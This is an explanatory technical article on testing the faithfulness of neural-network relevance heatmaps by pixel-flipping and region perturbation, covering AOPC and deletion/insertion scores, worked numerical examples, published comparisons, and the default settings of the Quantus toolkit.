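# Pixel-flipping and region perturbation: testing relevance heatmaps by removing pixels

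## What a heatmap claims and how flipping pixels tests it

Pixel-flipping and region perturbation test relevance heatmaps. A relevance heatmap gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it counted towards a neural network's output, and is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the image. An experimenter removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and records the network's output after every step. A fast fall in the output counts as evidence that the heatmap found the pixels the network relied on. Pixel-flipping removes single pixels, while region perturbation removes small patches.

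Pixel flipping tests a heatmap's faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as how accurately an explanation represents what a model does with one particular input. They describe two cases in which an unfaithful explanation does harm. A clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence may trust the model on the wrong grounds, and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction may correct the wrong thing. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, because a network can classify a photograph by a detail that no person would look at, and a faithful heatmap will then look wrong.

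### The score and the heatmap

An image classifier is a function. Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for the number the network returns for one class, say "dog". A higher f(x) means stronger support for that class. Most networks first compute a raw number for every class, called the logit or class score and written S_c for class c. They then turn the whole set into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

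P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The probabilities add up to 1, so each class's probability depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.67. If the second logit rises from 1 to 3 and the others stay the same, the first class's probability drops to 0.26. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to typify a class, because a procedure can maximise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits.

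Either number can serve as the target score, the output that the experimenter tracks while removing pixels. The experimenter chooses the class at the start, usually the one the network predicted for the intact image, and keeps tracking that class's score even after the network's prediction changes.

A heatmap assigns each pixel p a value h_p, computed from the image, the network and the pixel's position. Some methods give signed values, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it, while others give only a magnitude.

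### Common ways of making a heatmap

Gradient sensitivity measures how much f(x) changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value and keep the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, object that such a map shows which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, not which parts of the picture support classifying it as a car.

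Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The method sends activity backwards through the network, approximately reversing each layer's operations, until it reaches the pixels. It sets negative signals to zero along the way, so the heatmap shows no evidence against the class.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method starts with the output f(x) and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed to the one above. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. At least in the basic version, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores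 add up to f(x). Individual pixels can have negative scores.

A network's score can rise and then level off, and on the plateau the plain gradient is zero even for the pixel that caused the rise. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) addresses this by averaging each pixel's gradient as the image fades in from a baseline, usually a black image. The method then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The results add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score.

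Occlusion is the most direct approach. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The places where it dropped most were the important ones. In one of their pictures, covering a dog's face cut the probability of "pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball.

An edge filter such as the Sobel filter marks where brightness changes sharply. It is a useful control because it applies a fixed calculation to the image and uses nothing from the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used it as a control alongside a random ranking of pixels, reasoning that any method that uses the network should beat both.

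### Why there is no answer key

We can't grade a heatmap by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody has the correct one. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that an expert could not draw the true heatmap without understanding how the network decides.

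Judging a heatmap by eye is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector's output closely resembles the maps from some popular methods. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and recomputed the heatmaps. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, did not change however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the pixel scores were no longer related to the original ones. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have accepted an explanation from a network with randomised weights.

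Object outlines are a more defensible substitute. Many image collections include hand-drawn boxes or masks around the objects, and two common measures use them. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, and relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of total relevance that falls inside it. Both measure localisation, so both give misleading scores when the network uses something outside the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a 2026 paper on a heatmap method, notes that annotations show where a target is, not what the model relied on, so a classifier that uses context will lower a faithful map's score.

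Context is often real evidence for a classifier. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. In a more extreme case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an older type of image classifier, based on hand-built features. Its heatmaps for "horse" highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a source tag. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened the support for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Comparing the heatmap with an outline of the horse would have marked it wrong, even though it correctly showed what the classifier used. Some evidence has no outline at all. *Explaining AI-Image Detection*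 (2026) reports that, for a detector of AI-generated images, the signs of synthesis are a texture statistic spread over the picture.

Empty parts of an image can also be relevant. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 by the absence of strokes on the left, and Samek and colleagues use this example to show why a mask of the digit explains little. Telling a 3 from an 8 or a 9 requires both the inked pixels and the blank space, which the mask marks as background.

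In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours in MRI slices, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra training term that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network. With the extra term, the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of relevance inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Three faithfulness tests that delete or restore pixels showed no consistent improvement. One score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 (higher is better), another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. The two changes are smaller than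 the spread between the data splits, and the study used a single random seed, so the result is better read as no clear gain in faithfulness than as a loss. Earlier researchers had also predicted the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, so the tumour's outline is a poor standard for judging which pixels a network used.

### The original test on digits

Bach and colleagues proposed pixel-flipping in the same 2015 paper that introduced LRP. They ran it on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Almost every pixel in these images is close to either white or black, so "removing" a pixel has an obvious meaning. They rescaled the values so that white is −1 and black is 1, and a flip multiplies the pixel by −1, which turns white to black and black to white.

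Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training iterations. During training they shifted the digits by up to four pixels, so that the network would learn shapes rather than positions, and added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white. The training images therefore already contained some wrong pixels, though scattered noise is much milder than flips concentrated where a heatmap's values are highest.

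In the main runs, the authors used the test set's threes and fours, which they counted as 1,011 and 983 images. For each image, they computed an LRP heatmap for the true class, flipped pixels in a chosen order and averaged the network's prediction for that class over all images of the same digit. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists the choice between the true and the predicted class among the decisions that such tests are sensitive to, along with the size of the removed region and what replaces it.

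When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, regardless of their position in the image, the prediction for the true digit fell sharply. When they started with the pixels whose scores were nearest zero, it fell very slowly. This contrast is the central result, and it shows that the LRP scores had separated pixels that mattered to the network from pixels that hardly did.

Another run flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the digit, in the blank background. The prediction again fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. This happened because LRP had given positive relevance to the empty space on the left of the three, where an eight has its closing strokes, and flipping that space filled it with ink. Judging the heatmap against an outline of the digit would have counted all this relevance as error. Bach and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using segmentation masks as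 the standard.

They also tested negative scores. They computed a heatmap for the wrong class "eight" for each three, and for "nine" for each four. They then flipped the most negative pixels first, which were those that counted as evidence against the wrong class. The prediction for the true digit dropped steeply in both cases. Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights. But the fours turned into a "noisy blob on top of a stick", and the prediction for "nine" rose only moderately.

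Averaged over all ten digits, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first again soon changed the network's answer, while flipping near-zero pixels caused a much slower decline. The authors also plotted a curve for pixels flipped in random order, an early use of the random baseline that later studies compare their heatmaps against. They presented all these results as curves and example images, without a summary number, and called the analysis "semi-quantitative". In the examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time, about eight, until the label changed. The new label depended on the handwriting, so not all sevens turned into the same digit, and neither did all eights.

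The authors offered their method as a "starting point" and acknowledged its limits. They wrote that using digits slightly favours their method, because a network can learn such a geometric task well, and a well-trained network yields informative heatmaps. What the network learns about digits is also probably closer to what people see than what it learns about complicated scenes. Flipping a pixel also has no ready equivalent in photographs. A grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur, so an experimenter might need a different mask for each category.

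The comparison was also an easy test for LRP. It compared flipping LRP's top pixels with flipping the pixels LRP rated neutral and with flipping pixels at random, but it included no other heatmap method. Samek and colleagues compared LRP with other methods later in 2015, after extending the procedure to colour images.

### What the inference assumes

Written out, the step from a steep curve to a faithful heatmap needs three premises:

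1. The heatmap ranks the pixels by how much the network used them.
2. Removing what the network used lowers the target score.
3. Removal does nothing else to the score.

Flipping pixels tests the claim about the ranking. The other two are assumptions, and a curve can be misleading if either is false.

Removing pixels that a network used may not lower its score if the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its face or its tail, and its score is the larger of the two contributions. If the two are equally strong, deleting the face leaves the score unchanged, even though the face supported the answer as much as the tail did. The score falls only once both are gone. Hooker and colleagues raise the same problem for their own version of the test and respond by measuring at many levels of removal. A step-by-step procedure is partly protected in the same way, because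 it continues until the second copy of the evidence is removed too.

The dog also shows that "used" has more than one meaning. The face alone is enough for the model to produce its answer, but the model gives the same answer without it. An experimenter can test whether features are sufficient by keeping only the top-ranked ones, and whether they are necessary by deleting them. Shanklin and colleagues treat these as separate criteria of faithfulness and prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Pixel-flipping with the most relevant pixels first is a deletion test, so a heatmap that does well on it meets one of several criteria of faithfulness.

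The third premise, that removal has no other effect, is the disputed one. It fails in the digit experiment, where one can at least see what a flip adds. Flipping the blank space beside a three removes evidence for "three" but also adds evidence for "eight". If the target score is a softmax probability, the added evidence lowers it even when the logit for "three" doesn't change.

The side effects are harder to see with photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that an image with altered pixels may look unnatural, and that its score may drop simply because it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues likewise argue that, without retraining the model on altered images, an experimenter cannot tell whether the score fell because the removed pixels were informative or because the image had become off-distribution. Sundararajan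 and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of could not separate artefacts of the alteration, faults in the model and faults in the heatmap method, so they derived integrated gradients from axioms instead.

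## Running the test and computing the score

Inverting a black pixel has no equivalent in a colour photograph, and changing one pixel out of fifty thousand hardly affects the image. In 2015, Samek and colleagues addressed both problems by generalising pixel-flipping to region perturbation, in which each step can replace any set of neighbouring pixels with any values, such as random colours. Pixel-flipping is the special case in which each region is a single pixel and its value is inverted.

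### The procedure

For one image, the test runs as follows:

1. Choose an image x and a class, and record the target score f(x).
2. Compute the heatmap for that class on the intact image.
3. Divide the image into regions and pool the heatmap values inside each region into one number, usually their sum or mean.
4. Sort the regions by that number, highest first, and call them r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on.
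5. Overwrite r_1 with the replacement value and record f. Leave r_1 overwritten, overwrite r_2 as well, and record f again. Continue for L steps.

The experimenter repeats this for every image in the test set and averages the results. In symbols, the sequence of damaged images is

x(0) = x

x(k) = g(x(k−1), r_k), for k = 1, ..., L

where g is the removal function, which takes an image and a location and returns the image with that region overwritten. The image x(k) therefore lacks the k regions that the heatmap ranks highest. Removal is cumulative, unlike in an occlusion heatmap, where the experimenter uncovers each patch again before covering the next.

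The pooling step can change the ranking. Suppose the pixels in region A have relevance values of 3, 1 and −2, and those in region B have 2, 1 and 0. The sums are 2 and 3, so B ranks higher. If the experimenter takes absolute values before adding, the sums are 6 and 3, and A ranks higher. Sum and mean give the same order on a grid of equal squares, but with superpixels of different sizes, the sum favours the large ones.

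Experimenters normally compute the heatmap only once. The short algorithm in Samek and colleagues' 2020 review sorts before the loop and keeps that order throughout. This fits the claim under test, which is about the intact image. Once the dog's face has been removed, the network may start to rely on the tail, and a new heatmap might rank the tail first, but that heatmap would explain a different input. Recomputing would also take more computation, since every step would need a new heatmap. The recursion in the 2015 paper uses a fixed order too, although the paper calls the procedure "greedy" and "iterative", which could suggest re-ranking.

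When g fills a region with random colours, two runs on the same image give slightly different curves, so the experimenter runs the whole sequence several times and averages the curves.

### Turning the curve into a score

Plotting f(x(k)) against k gives the perturbation curve. To compare heatmap methods, Samek and colleagues reduce it to the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · mean over images of Σ_{k=0..L} [ f(x(0)) − f(x(k)) ]

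Each term is the total drop since the start, not since the previous step. The term for k = 0 is always zero. If the ranking is good, removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produces a steep drop and so a large AOPC.

Many papers report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. For one image, f(x(0)) is the same in every term, so it can come out of the sum:

AOPC = f(x) − 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} f(x(k)) = f(x) − AUC

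The two scores therefore give the same information about a ranking. If several heatmap methods explain the same network on the same images and are tested with the same steps, the method with the highest AOPC also has the lowest AUC. The formula also means that if f can't go below zero, AOPC can't exceed the intact image's score, f(x).

Rewriting the sum makes it clear how much an early drop counts. Let d_k = f(x(k−1)) − f(x(k)) be the drop at step k alone. That drop is part of the total at step k and at every later step, so it enters the sum L+1−k times:

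AOPC = 1/(L+1) · mean over images of Σ_{k=1..L} (L+1−k) · d_k

With 100 steps, a drop at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same drop at the last step, so a heatmap's score depends mostly on its top few regions.

"AUC" doesn't always mean this average. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, start the pixel-flipping curve after the first removal, so it excludes the intact image. Others plot the score against the fraction of the image removed and compute the area geometrically. These conventions usually rank methods similarly but give different scores.

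### An example with four regions

Take an image with four regions, A, B, C and D, and an intact score of 0.90. After removal of the regions listed, the network returns these scores:

| Regions removed | Target score |
|---|---|
| One | A 0.50, B 0.70, C 0.85, D 0.88 |
| Two | AB 0.30, AC 0.40, AD 0.45, BC 0.62, BD 0.66, CD 0.80 |
| Three | ABC 0.20, ABD 0.25, ACD 0.35, BCD 0.55 |
| All four | 0.10 |

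One heatmap ranks the regions in the order A, B, C, D. A second heatmap ranks them B, A, D, C. For comparison, a third order, C, A, D, B, is chosen without looking at any heatmap.

| Order | Intact | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | AUC | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| BADC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CADB | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

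For ABCD, the drops from the intact score are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which add up to 2.50 and average 0.50. Subtracting the average of the five scores on the curve, 0.40, from the intact score, 0.90, gives the same result.

No order can beat ABCD here, because it reaches the lowest possible score at every step. The arbitrary order still gets an AOPC of 0.38, partly because every order ends with the same fully overwritten image, whose drop of 0.80 contributes 0.16 to every AOPC. The average over all 24 possible orders is also 0.38, so an AOPC can't be judged without a random baseline. A single random order would be an unreliable baseline, since the 24 AOPCs range from 0.25 to 0.50.

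The other conventions give different values for the same curves. Leaving out the intact image lowers the AUC of ABCD from 0.40 to 0.275. Computing the area under straight lines between the points gives 0.375.

Some experimenters record whether the classifier's decision has changed instead of tracking a continuous score. For example, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) records +1 after a removal step if the classifier still gives its original answer and −1 if the answer has changed. Suppose the answer in the four-region example changes when the score falls below 0.5. BADC and CADB then both give +1, −1, −1, −1 and tie, although their AOPCs are 0.45 and 0.38. Such a curve shows when the decision changes, but not how far the score moves before or after.

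### Where to stop

An experimenter who cares only about the top of the ranking can stop early. This changes the scores and the gaps between them. The table shows the AOPC after one to four steps, with a further order, ADCB, added:

| Order | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.425 | 0.500 |
| BADC | 0.100 | 0.267 | 0.363 | 0.450 |
| CADB | 0.025 | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
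| ADCB | 0.200 | 0.283 | 0.350 | 0.440 |

After one step, ABCD scores twice as high as BADC and eight times as high as the arbitrary order. After four steps, it scores only 11% higher than BADC and 32% higher than the arbitrary order. The absolute gaps also shrink, from 0.100 to 0.050 and from 0.175 to 0.120. An author could therefore report a larger difference by stopping early.

The stopping point can change which heatmap scores better. ADCB scores better than BADC after one or two steps because it removes the most important region first, but worse after three or four because it leaves B, the second most important region, until last. When Samek and colleagues ran pixel-flipping on two ImageNet networks for their 2020 review, the curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first but flattened later. For such a method, a score after a few steps and a score after full removal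 may support different conclusions, so the results should include the curve itself.

AOPC can also peak and then decline as the number of steps grows. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports peaks after roughly 10 to 20 perturbations and attributes the decline to later steps removing less important pixels, whose small contributions dilute the large early ones when the formula divides by L+1. This can't be the full explanation if removal is cumulative and the formula is the one above. Each term measures the total drop from the intact image, so removing an irrelevant pixel leaves the term about as large as the one before it. The average declines only if the latest total drop is smaller than the average so far, which means that the target score has partly recovered even though more of the image has been removed. A declining AOPC is therefore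 a reason to inspect the curve.

### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues posted their paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2017. They used region perturbation to compare sensitivity heatmaps, deconvolution and LRP on three collections of photographs:

- ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set, which consists mainly of pictures of objects;
- MIT Places, a set of scenes such as rooms and streets;
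- SUN397, another set of scenes.

The test used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. An existing ImageNet network classified the images from the first dataset, and a network trained on MIT Places classified those from the other two, which contain scenes. Both networks were left unchanged. Each heatmap was computed for the predicted class, so the test needed no correct labels.

The regions were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. The authors filled every removed pixel with a colour drawn at random from a uniform distribution, because they didn't want the result to depend on a specialised kind of removal. They regard a region as relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Each run stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and they repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

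Two of the heatmap methods, sensitivity and deconvolution, needed a rule for combining the three colour channels. Both were tested with the largest absolute value and with the square root of the sum of squares.

They tested LRP with two rules for handling inputs that pull a neuron in opposite directions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 3 and −2 to its activation. These sum to 1, so sharing the relevance proportionally would give the inputs 18 and −12, and the values grow without limit as the sum approaches zero. The ε rule moves the sum away from zero by a constant ε before dividing, which keeps the values smaller but no longer preserves the total exactly. They used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The αβ rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. They used α = 2 and β = −1, which gives the two inputs 12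 and −6 and keeps the total at 6. They took these settings from the original LRP paper without tuning them.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with the ε rule slightly ahead of the αβ rule. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random baseline. The results were qualitatively the same when the evaluation was repeated with dropout active, which randomly switches off some neurons, as in training. All five authors had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, but that doesn't establish whether the test itself favours LRP.

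The gaps between the methods and the random baseline were much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene sets. According to the paper, a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. Removing random patches of a kitchen also removes evidence for "kitchen", while random patches of an object photograph often contain only background. A modest lead over random on scenes therefore doesn't by itself mean that a heatmap is poor.

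Sensitivity heatmaps did worst. On SUN397 they scored below the random baseline, but on MIT Places they were clearly better than random, at least over the first steps, although the same network classified both sets. The paper explains that the network was trained on MIT Places images, so the SUN397 images were off-distribution, or "outside the data manifold". In a part of image space where training has not shaped f properly, the local changes that a gradient measures may have little to do with the class. LRP and deconvolution give what the paper calls global explanations, which depend less on such local variation.

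This is plausible, but the two image sets may differ in other ways, and no experiment varied the distance from the training data while holding the rest constant. The paper gives a second reason for the low scores, which applies to all three datasets. A gradient gives the particular direction in which a pixel must change to lower the classifier's score, while random colours change the pixel in any direction.

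As a supporting measure, they compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts and so should compress well. On SUN397, the average PNG file was 154 KB for LRP, 166 KB for deconvolution and 183 KB for sensitivity, the same order as for AOPC. However, file size reflects noise rather than faithfulness, since a blank heatmap would compress best.

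In a last experiment, Samek and colleagues computed AOPC at different stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. AOPC rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They argue that a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on overall image statistics, so the better network yields more meaningful heatmaps. If so, AOPC could help judge a network without labelled test images.

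The evidence for this is thin, as the paper acknowledges in leaving a thorough study to later work. It comes from one small dataset, and the paper suggests the use only for networks with the same structure. The formula also points to a simpler explanation. Training usually makes a network more confident, which raises f(x) and leaves more room for the score to fall. If every score in the four-region example were half as large, the order ABCD would get 0.25 instead of 0.50, even though the ranking would be just as good.

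### Deletion and insertion

Much of the later literature uses a closely related pair of scores, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced together with a heatmap method of the same name. The method applies thousands of random masks to an image, one at a time, and records the class probability for each. A pixel's relevance is the average probability over the masks that left it visible.

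To compute the deletion score, the experimenter sets pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time and most relevant first, until none of the image remains. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of probability plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. Compared with region perturbation as Samek and colleagues ran it, the deletion test replaces pixels with a constant instead of random colours, ranks individual pixels instead of patches, and removes the whole image instead of stopping at 15.7% of it.

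To compute the insertion score, the experimenter works in reverse, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels, most relevant first. A good heatmap makes the probability rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the four-region example starts from the fully overwritten image, restoring the regions in the order ABCD gives scores of 0.10, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which average 0.65. The order BADC averages 0.60, and CADB averages 0.52. The three orders rank the same as under deletion, but the two rankings can differ in other cases because insertion tests which regions are enough to bring the class back.

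Petsiuk and colleagues restore pixels onto a blurred image because a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, the network may classify an oval patch of the picture on a grey background as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges that cause this. It works badly for deletion, though, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

They compared four heatmap methods on the ImageNet validation set with two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The methods were RISE, Grad-CAM, a sliding-window version of occlusion, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when superpixels are hidden.

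| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are stronger evidence than others. On VGG16, its insertion lead is about 0.05, while its deletion lead over LIME is only 0.0034. That deletion lead is weak evidence because the standard deviation of RISE's deletion score over three runs was 0.0025.

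Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. This partly contradicts Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from the better classifier. A more accurate network's prediction can persist for longer as pixels are removed, so a higher deletion score on ResNet50 doesn't necessarily mean that its heatmaps are worse.

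Both scores are still in use. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends insertion and deletion, or a test that involves retraining, to check how faithful RISE heatmaps of tissue images are. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses deletion, a blurred variant of deletion, and insertion, and warns that the results depend on how the experimenter removes or restores pixels.

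### What the test costs

Almost all the computing time goes into forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network on one image. With N images, L steps and R repetitions, a single ranking method needs

N · (1 + L · R)

forward passes. The random baseline counts as another method, and an experimenter who averages over several random orders pays for each of them. In the setup of Samek and colleagues, one method on one dataset took 5,040 · 1,001, or about five million passes. They report that two configurations of the test took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, and they settled on 5,040 images as a compromise between representative results and computing time. Graphics processors have made this much faster, but the number of passes is the same.

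The size of the regions has the most effect on the amount of computation. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, removing one pixel at a time takes 50,176 passes, while removing 224 at a time takes 224. Grouping the pixels into 100 superpixels reduces this to 100 passes, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* suggests such grouping to reduce the computation that deletion requires.

Fixing the order in advance also lets the experimenter prepare the whole sequence of damaged images and send it through the network in large batches, because no image depends on the network's response to an earlier one. Recomputing the heatmap after each step would make this impossible.

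For some methods, making the heatmap costs more than testing it. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, with one forward pass for each mask. Gradient-based methods and LRP are far cheaper. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured how many heatmaps per second each method produced on a graphics processor:

| Heatmap method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
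|---|---|---|
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Computing an LRP heatmap takes roughly three times as long as a forward pass, so a test with 100 steps and ten repetitions takes hundreds of times as long as computing the heatmap it evaluates.

### Software and its defaults

An experimenter doesn't have to write the loop by hand. Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes region perturbation and works with the two common machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its documentation cites the 2015 paper as the origin of the metric, but several default settings differ from the published experiment:

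| Setting | Samek and colleagues | Quantus default |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 9 by 9 pixels | 8 by 8 pixels |
| Replacement value | Uniform random colours | Black |
| Number of steps | 100 | 100 |
| Repetitions | 10 | No setting for this |
| Result | AOPC relative to random | A list of values for each image |
| Better direction | Higher | "Lower" |

By default, the software removes 12.8% of a 224 by 224 pixel image and tracks the softmax probability unless the user asks for logits. It also rescales the heatmap by its maximum, which keeps the regions in the same order if every value is divided by the same positive number. The option to take absolute values, which can change the order, is off by default.

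The last two rows of the table can be misleading. In Quantus' example notebook *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, region perturbation returns ten numbers for each image, some positive and some negative. Probabilities can't be negative, so these must be differences between the intact and damaged scores. The user still has to average them to get an AOPC. The label "lower" suits an area under the curve, but if the differences are drops from the intact score, as in the AOPC formula, higher is better. The sign is worth checking before ranking any methods, using an image where removing the top regions clearly lowers the score.

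The notebook also shows why one should check f(x) first. Many of the printed differences are smaller than a millionth, and some are smaller than a trillionth. In the number format that networks normally use, differences that small can arise only between probabilities close to zero. For those images, the run was apparently tracking a class to which the network gave almost no probability, so the score could hardly fall and the curves can't be used to judge the heatmaps. The notebook is meant to demonstrate the software, not to serve as an experiment, but the same mistake is easy to make with real data if the labels don't match the network's class numbering.

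Quantus also has a separate pixel-flipping metric. By default, it replaces one pixel per step with black, and it can return an AUC for each image. The notebook raises the step to 224 pixels to keep the computation manageable. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.6.0 added batched evaluation for pixel-flipping and four other metrics. Region perturbation isn't among them, so it may run more slowly than pixel-flipping.

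Two other metrics in Quantus follow the same scheme. Selectivity removes patches, which Quantus fills with black by default. IROF (iterative removal of features) ranks superpixels by their mean relevance and reports the area over the curve. Quantus fills the removed superpixels with the mean colour by default. The InterpretDL toolkit has one evaluator that sets pixels to zero starting with the most relevant, and another that starts with the least relevant. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour from the images, a pixel set to zero has that average colour rather than black.

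The Quantus developers state that the original authors have not verified the toolkit's implementations, so results may differ from those of the published metrics. In the *User guidelines*, they advise users to read the original paper and check how the replacement value, normalisation and treatment of signs affect the outcome. A result described only as "region perturbation, computed with Quantus" omits most of what a reader needs to reproduce it. At a minimum, a report should give the software version, the target score, the region size, the replacement value, the number of steps and repetitions, and the score of a random order under the same settings.

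## Choosing which pixels to remove first

Every removal curve so far came from overwriting the most relevant regions first (MoRF). In an appendix to their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues also define the reverse, least relevant first (LeRF). If the heatmap ranks the regions well, the target score should stay near its original value for most of the run and fall quickly at the end. A high AUC and a low AOPC are therefore good under LeRF, the opposite of MoRF.

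Many papers call the two orders MIF and LIF, for most and least influential (or important) first. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests heatmaps for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), calls them "Positive" and "Negative" perturbation. It measures the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

### What each order tests

A heatmap can pass either the MoRF (most relevant first) or the LeRF (least relevant first) test and fail the other. MoRF tests whether the network's output depends on the top-ranked regions, while LeRF tests whether the output is preserved when the bottom-ranked regions are removed.

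For example, a picture of a dog might have three regions (face, tail and background). One heatmap ranks them face, tail, background, while a worse one ranks them face, background, tail. One network can recognise a dog from either the face or the tail, while another needs both. Both networks give the intact picture a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 when the network can no longer recognise the dog.

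| Network | Removal | Curve for face, tail, background | Curve for face, background, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | MoRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Either part is enough | LeRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Both parts are needed | MoRF | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Both parts are needed | LeRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

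When either part is enough, only MoRF reveals the worse heatmap's mistake. When the network needs both, only LeRF does.

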